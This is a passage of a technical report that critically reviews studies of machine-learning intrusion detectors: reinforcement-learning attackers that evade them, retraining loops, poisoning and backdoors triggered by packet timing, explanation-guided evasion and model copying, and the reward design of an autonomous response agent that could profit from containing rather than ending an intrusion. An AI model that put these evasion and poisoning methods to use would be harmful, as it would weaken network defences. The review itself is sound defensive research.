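5. Retrain the detector on the original data, a selection of stored evasions labelled malicious, and a sample of benign traffic. Stop when the F1 score (explained below) on held-out attacks reaches 0.99, or after 50 passes through the data.
6. Test this candidate on validation traffic and held-out attacks. It replaces the old detector only if F1 improves and the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that it flags, stays "bounded".

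The last step is a promotion check, and its exact rule is unclear. Ioannou and colleagues give no number for the bound, and elsewhere they require the false-positive rate to fall. Two of their three main detectors made no errors on the test data, so a rule that required improvement on ordinary traffic would probably have rejected every candidate for those two. The improvement presumably has to come from the held-out attacks.

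### The attacker's reward

After each step the attacker receives

$$R = (1-P) - 0.1\,\lVert\delta\rVert + D + 5\cdot[P<0.5]$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes made in that step and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $D$ is −1 if the anomaly detector flags the flow and +0.1 if it does not. The attacker gets the bonus of 5 only when $P$ falls below 0.5. At that point the detector calls the flow benign and the attempt ends.

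If $P$ is 0.3, the length is 0.4 and the anomaly detector flags the flow, the reward is 0.7 − 0.04 − 1 + 5 = 4.66. The table compares this with three other outcomes for a step of the same length.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evades the detector ($P$ = 0.3) | 5.76 | 4.66 |
| Fails to evade it ($P$ = 0.6) | 0.46 | −0.64 |

An evasion that the anomaly detector flags earns about ten times the reward of a failure that it doesn't flag, so the attacker has little reason to avoid the detector if doing so makes evasion harder. An attacker with a strong incentive to do both would be a tougher test of the whole system.

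The penalty for large changes is weaker still. Each step can change a feature by at most 10% of its range, so with 39 features the length of a step's change is at most $0.1\sqrt{39} \approx 0.62$ and the penalty is at most 0.06. Changes also accumulate across steps, so ten steps could move a feature across its entire range.

The reward even encourages the attacker to delay evasion. With the discount factor of 0.99 used by Ioannou and colleagues, nine unflagged failures at 0.46 each, followed by an unflagged evasion, are worth about 9.2, compared with 5.76 for evading at once. They write that ending the attempt at the first success stops the attacker from collecting reward through unnecessary steps, but the attacker influences when that success comes. An attacker rewarded only for success might need fewer queries.

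### How accuracy can hide missed attacks

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged flows that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing. The DReLAB test data contain 387,365 benign flows and 18,655 malicious ones. A detector that called every flow benign would classify 95.4% of them correctly but have an F1 of 0.

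Ioannou and colleagues call this the accuracy illusion. They illustrate it by comparing an accuracy of 99.99% with an F1 of 0. This exaggerates the effect, because they measured the accuracy on ordinary test data before the attack and the F1 on altered flows. If every attack in the test data had evaded the detector, accuracy would have been at most 95.4%.

F1 can mislead too. The 17,411 held-out attacks include no benign flows, so precision on them is always 1, and an F1 of 0.99 requires a recall of only 98%. Retraining could stop with about 345 of those attacks still undetected. A detector that flagged all traffic would have an F1 of 1. Only the limit on false positives rules out such a detector, so it matters that the limit has no stated value.

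### What the near-perfect scores measure

The group trained attackers with four reinforcement-learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDQN and SAC). All four reduced the F1 of all three main detectors to 0.0000 when the defence used neither retraining nor an anomaly detector. The fastest, A2C, needed 17 minutes on average, while the slowest, SAC, needed more than four hours. The group did not compare the attacks with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much the learning contributed.

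The next table gives F1 for the A2C attacker with the anomaly detector WGAN-GP in place. CICIDS2017 is an older and noisier network traffic dataset.

| Dataset and detector | Before attack | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReLAB, neural network | 1.0000 | 0.0085 | 0.9998 |
| DReLAB, random forest | 0.9999 | 0.0091 | 0.9999 |
| DReLAB, boosted trees | 0.9999 | 0.0088 | 0.9997 |
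| CICIDS2017, neural network | 0.9821 | 0.0000 | 0.9784 |
| CICIDS2017, random forest | 0.9837 | 0.0031 | 0.9801 |
| CICIDS2017, boosted trees | 0.9812 | 0.0000 | 0.9776 |

DReLAB's apparent full recovery in the last column comes from testing on the same ordinary data as in the first column, without the new attacks. The original neural network scored 1.0000 on those data before any retraining. The last score shows that retraining did little harm to ordinary detection, but it doesn't measure whether the retrained detector resists attack.

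One experiment addresses that question. The group trained a new A2C attacker from scratch against the retrained neural network, and F1 fell to 0.31. If there were few false alarms, that means a recall of about 18%, so roughly four in five attacks still got through. Retraining did help, since the first attacker had reduced F1 to zero after 500 training episodes, while the new one trained for 1,200. The group also writes that the new attacker reached the same evasion rate as the first, which is hard to reconcile with the higher F1. The new attacker made smaller changes over more queries, which made it harder for the anomaly detector to flag. A second round of retraining brought F1 back to 0.9998, again on ordinary test data, and the group doesn't report a test against a third attacker.

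The attacks that got through exploited residual weaknesses, as did most of the attacks that beat the retrained Go programs. Two rounds are too few to show whether attacks on the intrusion detector would keep getting harder.

The attackers may also have altered flows from the training data, although Ioannou and colleagues state that they built the attacked sets from malicious flows the detectors had not seen. Only 37,310 malicious flows lie outside the training data, but two of the three detectors missed 87,055 altered flows each, one fewer than the 87,056 malicious flows in the training data. The third detector missed 69,644, and adding the 17,411 held-out attacks also gives 87,055. If the altered flows did come from the training data, the detectors' failure would be just as real, but the held-out attacks would be an easier promotion test than attacks built from new flows.

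### The anomaly detectors

The group tried four anomaly detectors. An autoencoder compresses each flow, reconstructs it and flags flows that it reconstructs badly. An isolation forest flags flows that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The GAN and WGAN-GP detectors come from networks trained to tell real benign traffic from generated imitations. The table shows the share of each attacker's flows that each detector flagged and, from a separate test, the share of benign flows it flagged.

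| Anomaly detector | A2C | DDQN | PPO | SAC | Benign flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 59.4% | 19% |
| GAN | 95.2% | 89.4% | 96.0% | 70.5% | 22% |
| WGAN-GP | 96.9% | 99.0% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 4% |
| Isolation forest | 60.8% | 58.9% | 59.5% | 62.0% | 6% |

WGAN-GP is clearly the best, but its 4% false-alarm rate is still high. Ioannou and colleagues calculate that a network with a million benign flows a day would get 40,000 false alarms daily. They report 96% precision for WGAN-GP, which implies a test with about as many attacks as benign flows. With 21 benign flows for every attack, as in their main dataset, precision would be about 54%.

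With SAC as the attacker, using either the autoencoder or the isolation forest as the screen lowered average F1 after retraining by 0.2 compared with using no screen. The group suggests that these screens passed on too few evasions to learn from, which it calls poisoning by omission. That explanation is doubtful, because the isolation forest flagged slightly fewer of the other attackers' flows than of SAC's and did no comparable harm there.

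The numbers fit a different explanation, that one detector in five ended up calling every flow benign. Its F1 would have dropped by 1 and its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, which would lower the five-detector averages by 0.2 and 0.92 points respectively. Average accuracy did fall by 0.92 points in both cases, and the system includes five kinds of detector. Whatever the cause, a promotion check on ordinary traffic should have rejected a detector that had become so much worse, so either the check did not cover these runs or it failed.

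### Changing only what an attacker controls

In the main experiments, the attacker could change all 39 features independently, including some that the network protocol or the operating system sets. The group therefore ran a test in which the attacker could change only 12 features, all measures of timing or volume that an attacker could influence by pausing between packets or padding them. F1 still collapsed and recovered, and the attacker needed somewhat more attempts. The group gives no F1 figures for this test.

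Even those 12 features depend on one another. A flow of 100 packets over 10 seconds has a rate of 10 packets per second. If the attacker stretches it to 20 seconds, the rate falls to 5 unless the attacker also sends more packets. An attacker that edits duration and rate separately can produce a flow that no real traffic would generate. The attacker also saw the exact value of $P$ after every step, which is an unrealistic advantage, although the group reports that the collapse persisted when the attacker had three or five steps instead of ten.

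### How misleading traffic could enter the loop

Every stored evasion in these experiments began as a botnet flow, so the label "malicious" was always correct. In a deployed system, the label could be wrong. If the system stored every flow that WGAN-GP flagged, false alarms on a network with a million benign flows a day would reach the 20,000-flow retraining threshold in about twelve hours, even without an attack. The system would then train the detector to treat those benign flows as malicious.

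An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless traffic that resembles a company's backup service but is odd enough to be flagged. After retraining, the detector might block the real backups. The attacker could also target the benign sample by sending harmless flows with an unusual rhythm until the detector learns to treat that rhythm as a sign of safe traffic, then using the same rhythm in a real attack. Retraining would introduce both weaknesses, which resemble the poisoning of a single batch of images described earlier, but the damage would last until someone undid it.

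*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes two obstacles to such an attack. The poisoned samples must escape detection, and an attacker who does not know when retraining happens has to inject them repeatedly. Triggering retraining by a count of evasions weakens the second obstacle, because an attacker can make retraining happen sooner by sending more suspicious traffic.

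Ioannou and colleagues argue that their anomaly detectors, promotion check, benign sample, low learning rate and audit logs make the system resistant to poisoning. They also offer human review of stored flows, but acknowledge that it would not scale to a heavy attack. They did not test these defences against poisoning and leave that for future work. Such a test should cover the screen and the detector together. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against tools that detect changes in the data.

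### What a promotion check would miss

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured poisoning in a similar loop. Its detector learns new kinds of attack in stages and keeps a store of earlier examples, which it revisits at every update to avoid forgetting them. The researchers corrupted that store in two ways.

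Changing the labels of stored examples reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. Such a detector would fail any reasonable promotion check. The other method planted a backdoor triggered by an unusual pattern in the gaps between packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but between 95% and 100% of the malicious flows that carried the trigger evaded detection. This detector would probably pass a check based on accuracy or F1, and testing on held-out attacks would not reveal the backdoor unless some of them carried the trigger. The corrupted examples would also stay in the store and affect later updates.

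A backdoor may need very few poisoned flows. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, poisoned a neural network trained on a successor to CICIDS2017. The table shows how often brute-force attacks carrying the trigger passed as benign, before and after a repair that removes the neurons most involved in the backdoor and retrains the network on clean data.

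| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%. In a training set the size of the one Ioannou and colleagues used, 0.005% would be about 95 flows, compared with the 20,000 evasions that start each round. The datasets and detectors differ, so this comparison is only a rough one. Timing features were the most effective triggers and are among the easiest for an attacker to control.

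An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training labels. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) did this by adding traffic that the defender labelled correctly. The attack worked even when the added traffic made up as little as 0.1% of the training data.

A better promotion check would look for the backdoor itself. For each feature, Spelter and colleagues search for the smallest change that makes the detector classify most malicious flows as benign. This search alone is not enough, because clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned detector, the feature that carried the trigger ranked only 21st. The group therefore runs the same search on a reference detector trained on a small set of trusted data, and ranks features by how much the results for the two detectors differ. When flow duration carried the trigger,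 it scored 1.07 and the next feature scored 0.67. With another trigger, the poisoned feature ranked a close second.

In a retraining loop, the trusted data would have to be isolated from live traffic. Retraining on evasions is also supposed to change how the detector responds to certain features, so a candidate could differ from the reference even without poisoning. The group did not test this possibility.

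Deliberately training on poisoned examples is a riskier defence. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) studied detectors for household and industrial devices that learn continuously from incoming traffic. To defend against flipped labels, they added examples with flipped labels to each training batch. Without an attack, this lowered one detector's F1 from 0.911 to 0.550 and another's from 0.911 to 0.124. When the attacker flipped every label, the second detector scored 0.904, compared with 0.049 without the defence. This is probably because, with only two classes, flipping a flipped label restores the correct one.

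The paper's F1 scores also need careful interpretation because they are averages over both classes, weighted by class size. A detector that gave every flow the more common label would score 0.914 on the paper's data, exactly what three of the five detectors scored before any poisoning.

### Choosing how to update

Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, use reinforcement learning on both sides. Their attacker alters packets directly, for example by changing the time-to-live value, which limits how many network hops a packet can make. The group chose changes that should leave the packet working, so this is a more realistic attack than editing flow features. The defender's policy chooses among four ways to update a boosted-tree detector:

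- Online learning trains on a few randomly chosen new samples.
- Active learning asks for the correct labels of the samples the detector is least sure about.
- Continual learning combines samples the detector is sure about with ones it is not.
- Pseudo-labelling trains on the detector's own confident predictions as if they were correct.

The defender earns 10 when test accuracy exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise its reward is

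$$-10r + 50\,(\text{accuracy now} - \text{accuracy before})$$

where $r$ is the share of the training data used. Using 10% of the data to gain two percentage points therefore earns −1 + 1 = 0. The attacker and defender take turns, and the attacker gets the updated detector before its next turn, so the results include attacks on the adapted detector.

On CICIDS2017, an attacker trained with SAC cut accuracy from 97% to 64% before the defender adapted, and from 92% to 78% afterwards. On a newer dataset of traffic from household devices, adaptation did not improve detection under attack and made ordinary detection worse. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, stayed at 68% under attack and fell from 98% to 86% without an attack.

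Pseudo-labelling had the worst average reward, −4.66, compared with 0.22 for active learning and 0.15 for online learning, and the policy used it less as training went on. It also exposes the detector to poisoning, because an attack that the detector confidently mistakes for benign traffic becomes a training example with the wrong label. Rivas and colleagues recommend small random samples with correct labels when time is short, and found that as few as 20 examples could be enough. They don't describe checking a retrained detector before deploying it, though a simple test on ordinary traffic would have caught the 12-point loss on the household data.

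## Explanations used to attack a reinforcement-learning intrusion detector

The attackers in the previous section computed a separate change to disguise each malicious flow. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many different inputs, so an attacker can compute it once in advance and apply it to every flow. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed universal perturbations against intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning, and used attributions to decide which features to change most.

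### The detector and the attacker

The main detector is a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the reward for each action it could take. Here the state is a network flow from CICIDS2018, a successor to CICIDS2017, and the action is to label that flow benign or malicious. The detector estimates a value $Q(x,a)$ for giving flow $x$ the label $a$, then picks the label with the higher value.

Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to make detection adaptive, but the detector they attacked was static because its training ended before the attack began. They also attacked a larger deep Q-network and detectors trained with PPO and A2C, but none trained with supervised learning, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning made evasion easier or harder.

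The attacker knew almost everything: the neural network's structure, weights and gradients, and how the defender prepared the data. The attacker aimed to make the detector classify malicious flows as benign.

### What probabilistic robustness measures

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random change of limited size leaves the model's answer correct:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\epsilon)=\Pr_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

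Here $f$ gives the model's label, $y$ is the correct label, and $\delta$ is a random change no larger than $\epsilon$. If 990 of 1,000 random changes leave the label correct, the estimate is 0.99. Under the min-max formula, the same flow would count as vulnerable because at least ten changes make the model mislabel it.

The attack uses this measure in reverse. It looks for an altered flow $x+\delta$ with a probabilistic robustness of 0 within some distance $k$, which means the detector is wrong about every flow in that neighbourhood. Suppose another malicious flow $x'$ lies within $k$ of $x$. Adding the same $\delta$ to both leaves the distance between them unchanged, so $x'+\delta$ lies within $k$ of $x+\delta$ and the detector gets it wrong too. With a larger $k$, the same change works on more flows. Earlier researchers had used $k$ to choose among finished attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues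 adjust $\delta$ to increase $k$.

The reasoning is sound, but the $k$ they calculate is only an estimate. They start from the altered flow, follow the gradient until the detector gives the correct label, and measure the distance covered. A correctly labelled flow may be closer in another direction. They also keep the largest of several such estimates, which makes an overestimate more likely. The "guaranteed" region of errors may therefore contain correctly labelled flows, so the case for the attack depends on the measured results.

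### How much the explanations helped

The explanation-guided attack uses integrated gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the "benign" answer, averaged over 10,000 flows. It then allots more of the permitted change to the features with the highest scores.

The attack success rate in the table is the share of malicious flows that the detector missed. The limit applies to the total change, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

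| Limit | Success without explanations | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 20% | about "10%" more effective |
| 0.09 | 72% | little or none |
| Above 0.13 | probably above 82% | some further gain |

The last success rate is calculated from an F1 score below 0.3, assuming few false alarms. The group does not say whether the "10%" is relative or in percentage points, so a starting rate of 20% could become 30% or only 22%.

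Accuracy again understates the damage. It was still 73% at a limit of 0.09, but the published figures are consistent with a test set in which about 36% of flows were malicious. On such a set, a detector that labelled every flow benign would score about 64%.

The comparison is also biased towards the explanations. The method builds one change with attributions and one without, and keeps whichever makes the detector miss more malicious flows, so adding explanations can't make the result worse on the flows used for that choice, even if the attributions are useless. Replacing the attributions with random weights, and again keeping the better version, would show how much the attributions contribute, but the group doesn't report such a test.

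It is also unclear why attributions should help an attacker who already has the gradients. Zhang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients rank features by how useful they are to change. This is not true in general, because an attribution measures how much a feature contributed to the current score, not how much changing the feature would alter it. Suppose the score for "benign" is $5a+b$, and a flow has $a=0$ and $b=0.8$. With a baseline of zero, $a$ receives an attribution of 0 and $b$ receives 0.8, but raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while raising $b$ by 0.1 adds only 0.1.

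Even without explanations, the attack generally beat five earlier universal attacks. The closest was the group's own attack from *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which matched it at a limit of 0.09. The 2025 paper reports that its universal change also beat two attacks that tailor a change to each flow. Those two were probably weak comparisons, because a well-designed tailored attack could always use the universal change under the same limits and so should never do worse.

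On two other datasets, the new attacks succeeded about 43% of the time (NSL-KDD) and 78% of the time (UNSW-NB15). Changes computed on one CICIDS2018 detector also fooled other detectors trained on the same data. This matters for adaptive defences because a retrained detector might have the same weakness as the one it replaced. However, the researchers did not retrain a detector on the universal change and attack it again.

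### Would the altered traffic still work?

The attack directly changes five features: the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and the flow's duration. It then recalculates eight others, such as packets per second, and leaves the rest unchanged. This is more realistic than changing every feature independently, as the main experiments in the previous section did, but it doesn't ensure that real traffic could produce the altered flows.

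Some of the features the group keeps fixed should change. For example, CICIDS2018 also records the average gap between packets, which must grow if the same packets take longer to send, but the group does not recalculate it.

The final step can also undo the recalculation, because it shrinks the changes to fit the limit. In the earlier example, stretching 100 packets from 10 seconds to 20 lowers the rate from 10 packets per second to 5. If the final step halves both changes, the duration becomes 15 seconds and the rate becomes 7.5, but 100 packets over 15 seconds is a rate of about 6.7.

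An attacker also has limited control over the five features. The victim's machine sends the packets in one direction, so the attacker can influence those packets only indirectly. The attacker can usually add packets or wait longer, but removing packets may remove part of the attack, and a delay can defeat an attack that works by flooding a server. Zhang and colleagues altered recorded features offline and sent no traffic, so they could not check whether any attack still worked.

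Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, did run their altered attacks. They used a version of SHAP that needs only a detector's inputs and output scores, chose one feature to change in each case, and found a way to change it in real traffic. They then sent the altered password-guessing and web attacks between two virtual machines. The attacks still worked, and between 96% and 100% of the malicious traffic evaded detection in four combinations of attack and detector. This is much better evidence that explanation-guided evasion is practical, but they chose the changes by hand and did not compare the results with those of an unguided attacker.

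### Guided and unguided attackers

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker that chose features by their SHAP values with one that chose them at random. The detector reads six header fields from each of the first ten packets of a connection, 60 numbers in all, and had an F1 of 99.96%. Each attacker could try up to three features per connection, one at a time, and stopped once the detector classified the connection as benign.

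| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that evaded detection | 94 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Features tried in total | 112 | 192 to 300 |

The second row follows from the rules. The guided attacker succeeded with its first feature on 94 connections and failed with all three on the other six, so it tried 94 + 18 = 112 features in total. The random attacker failed with all three on 46 connections and needed between one and three for each of the others. Mangiacapre and colleagues do not report the number of queries, which would be higher because an attacker may have to test many values of a feature before the detector's answer changes. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that attacks needing many queries are more likely to be detected.

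The gap between 94% and 54% probably overstates the value of the explanations. The two attackers faced different sets of connections, though this may matter little. More importantly, the random attacker did not learn from its successes. If each random choice had the same chance $p$ of working, then $1-(1-p)^3=0.54$, which makes $p$ about 23%. At that rate, an attacker would need four or five tries on average to find a useful feature. Several features worked on nearly every connection where the random attacker tried them, so an attacker that reused the first feature that worked could soon do almost as well as the guided one.

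The guided attacker also had more access than a true black-box attacker, because the version of SHAP used here needs the network's internal calculations. An attacker could get the same information if the defender published the attributions.

### Who computes the explanation

An attacker may not need access to the real detector. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker trains substitute models on public malicious traffic, finds the features that are important and sensitive in those models, and uses them to alter flows. The attacker gets no feedback from the target, but the average success rate was still 70% because different models often rely on the same fragile features.

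When the attacker computes the explanations, on the real model or on a copy, the weakness is residual, because the attack would work just as well if the defender had never used an explanation tool. Withholding the defender's explanations would not stop it.

A defender can introduce a weakness by supplying explanations that the attacker could not otherwise obtain. For example, a security company might send every customer an alert that lists the features behind it, with their scores. An attacker could open an account, send test traffic and read the scores. Any attack that succeeds only because of those scores exploits that weakness. Researchers could measure it with a paired experiment that gives the same attacker the same number of queries with and without the published explanations. None of these evasion studies ran such an experiment.

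### Copying a model from its explanations

Published explanations can reveal the model. The login detector in the table near the start of the report multiplies three features by weights of 3, 0.5 and −2. Its gradient is those weights, so one gradient explanation reveals the whole model. Someone who saw only the scores would need three queries to find the weights.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that the advantage extends to neural networks. They trained a copy to match both the original's outputs and its gradients. For a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the copy needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned gradients, and 1,000 when they returned only predictions. With larger networks on colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. The results were practically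 the same with SmoothGrad, an explanation method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Gradients help an attacker because each one contains a number for every input feature. An attacker who can see exact scores can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes about 76 extra queries for a flow with 76 features. Publishing gradients saves this attacker those queries but provides nothing fundamentally new. But if a service blocked users after 100 queries, the attacker in the digit experiment could make a good copy of the model only with gradients. The attacker could then study the copy in private and would need few or no queries for later attacks.

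### Revealing who was in the training data

Explanations can also help with membership inference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used the fact that training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples. Small changes to those examples then have little effect on the output, so their gradients tend to be small. The attacker calculates how much the gradient varies across features:

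$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$$

where $\phi_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average. If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

Half the records in each test were training records, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack did better than guessing on two of six datasets, one of shopping histories and one of hospital stays. Both models had overfitted badly; the hospital model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% on new data. Explanations from LIME and SmoothGrad gave the attacker no advantage over guessing.

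The risk to an intrusion detector may be smaller. In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no connection between gradients and training-set membership when there were 100 features or fewer, and the detectors in these studies use between 39 and 76 features. Explanations also added nothing when the attacker already had a stronger source of information, such as the model's loss on each record.

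Explanations that point to influential training examples are much more dangerous, because they reveal the records directly. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set this way for datasets with many features. A detector that explained an alert by showing similar past traffic could expose one customer's traffic to another.

### Limiting the leak

*DeepLeak* (2026) used a stronger membership attack on 15 explanation methods and found that their default settings can reveal far more than earlier studies had reported. Limiting extreme attributions, adding noise and hiding some features reduced the leakage by up to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. The 95% is the best case, so a defender would need to measure the leakage for the explanation method in use.

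Other defences change the training. *TIER* (2026) addresses an attack that hides the most or least important pixels and measures how the model's confidence falls. It trains the model so that this pattern reveals less about whether an image was in the training data. This reduced the attack's success on five datasets with seven explanation methods. *Explanations Leak* (2026) studies differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can influence the result, and warns that it can make both predictions and explanations worse.

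The defence MemGuard disguises a model's predictions to hide which records it was trained on. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that attackers who also saw the attributions could still rank a training record above a new one about 87% to 89% of the time. The survey also notes that adding noise to published attributions does not protect against explanations that attackers derive themselves.

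### Why defenders still want explanations

An analyst deciding whether to disconnect a hospital server needs more than a score. Mangiacapre and colleagues point out that explanations help analysts understand and check a detector's decisions, but are dangerous if attackers can see them too. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) also uses explanations for defence, to detect evasion, although an attacker may be able to falsify them, as with the image classifiers.

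A defender can therefore keep detailed explanations for the analysts who need them, record who views them, and send customers a plain alert. This removes much of the weakness that explanations introduce, with little downside. It does not protect against an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account or an attacker who has a copy of the model.

Weaknesses that the explanations reveal should still be fixed, even if access to the explanations is restricted. In the experiment by Mangiacapre and colleagues, the guided attacker needed to change only the time-to-live value of the fourth packet. In benign traffic that value was usually 128, a common default, and in malicious traffic it never was. The detector had probably learned which machines in the test network ran the attacks. An analyst who saw that explanation before deployment could have retrained the detector without the field. Hiding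 the explanation would have left the weakness in place, and the random attacker found it too.

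## DeepXplain: a network defender rewarded for its explanations

The attackers in the previous section used explanations to find features worth changing, but a defender can also learn from them, as the LIME-guided image classifiers did. *DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that responds to intrusions by itself. The agent can disconnect a machine, lock an account or restore files from a backup, and its training favours responses whose explanations score well on a set of formulas.

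DeepXplain is designed to defend against intruders who stay in a network for a long time and work in stages, from scouting to stealing data. *DeepStage* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) had already introduced a similar agent without explanations, and DeepXplain uses the same test network, attacks and list of responses as DeepStage.

### From system events to a response

The agent repeats these steps every five minutes:

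1. Collect events. Each machine logs actions such as a process starting or opening a file, and network sensors add alerts.
2. Build a provenance graph, a record of which events caused which. Its nodes are processes, files, network connections and alerts, and its edges link causes to effects.
3. Summarise the graph. A graph neural network, which combines information about each node with information about its neighbours, compresses the graph into 128 numbers.
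4. Estimate the stage of the intrusion. A recurrent network reads the summaries in order and gives a probability to each of seven stages, one of which is normal operation.
5. Update a belief, a list of numbers that stands for the agent's view of the situation. It combines the new summary, the stage probabilities and the agent's last response with the previous belief.
6. Choose one of 29 responses, which range from extra logging to disconnecting a machine.

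DeepXplain then explains the result in three ways.

- For the graph, a tool called GNNExplainer looks for a small part that is enough to produce the same stage estimate, and scores the importance of each node and edge. The system keeps the top nodes until they hold at least 90% of the total importance.
- For time, it calculates how strongly each earlier summary affects the probability of the estimated stage.
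- For the action, it calculates how strongly each number in the belief affects the probability of the chosen response. This is the policy attribution.

### What each response earns

The basic reward, which DeepXplain inherits from DeepStage, weighs progress against disruption:

$$R = \alpha_k S - 0.1\,\beta_k C$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the intruder falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage stays the same and 0 if the intruder advances. $C$ is the cost of the response, which ranges from 0.01 for routine monitoring to 0.90 for returning a machine to an earlier snapshot. The value for disconnecting a machine is 0.80. The weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ depend on the stage $k$. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for the typical weights that Phan and colleagues list.

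| Stage | Weight on security | Weight on cost | Earned if the stage stays the same | Charge for disconnecting a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Spreading to other machines | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.104 |
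| Taking orders from outside | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.128 |
| Stealing data | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

With these weights, the agent receives no penalty for disconnecting a machine during normal operation. Once an intrusion has begun, the two weights are nearly equal. Disconnecting a machine then increases the immediate reward if it raises the chance of pushing the intruder back, rather than holding the intruder in place, by more than about 16 percentage points. The penalty is the same for a spare laptop and a payroll server, and it applies only in the step when the agent acts, however long the machine stays offline.

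Phan and colleagues write that the weight on cost typically falls in later stages so that the agent can respond more forcefully, but the weights they list increase.

The agent can also earn more by containing a late intrusion than by ending it. If an intruder is stealing data, holding the intruder at that stage for ten steps earns 10 × 1.0 = 10 before costs. Removing the intruder at once earns 2.0, and nine steps of normal operation then earn 0.15 each, for a total of 3.35. These weights give the defender the wrong incentive once an intruder gets that far, although the trained agents usually stopped intruders earlier and so may never have learned to exploit the difference.

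### Adding the explanation to the objective

DeepXplain trains its policy to maximise

$$J = J_{\text{RL}} - 0.1\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.05\,\text{Conf}$$

where $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected total of the basic rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ measures how far the policy attribution is from the evidence:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \left(\phi_{\text{policy},i} - \phi_{\text{evidence},i}\right)^2$$

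The system scales the policy attribution $\phi_{\text{policy}}$ so that its entries add up to 1. It computes the evidence $\phi_{\text{evidence}}$ from a sum of the network's internal descriptions of the nodes, weighted by importance. It combines this sum with the stage probabilities and converts the result to the same features and scale as the policy attribution. A small alignment loss means that the agent's choice depends on roughly the same features that the explanation highlights.

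Conf is a confidence score for the explanation:

$$\text{Conf} = 0.4\,C_{\text{graph}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{time}} + 0.4\,C_{\text{policy}}$$

- $C_{\text{graph}}$ is the share of the total node importance that the retained nodes hold.
- $C_{\text{time}}$ is 1 if all the importance falls in one five-minute window and 0 if it is spread evenly over all of them. In between, it is one minus the entropy (a measure of spread) divided by its largest possible value.
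- $C_{\text{policy}}$ is the cosine similarity between the policy attribution and the evidence, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

For example, suppose the belief has only two features. The policy attribution is (0.7, 0.3) and the evidence is (0.5, 0.5). The alignment loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the cosine similarity is about 0.93. If the graph term is 0.9 and the time term is 0.5, then

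$$\text{Conf} = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.93 \approx 0.83$$

The two explanation terms together add about 0.034 to the objective (−0.1 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.83). If the attribution matched the evidence exactly, they would add 0.043.

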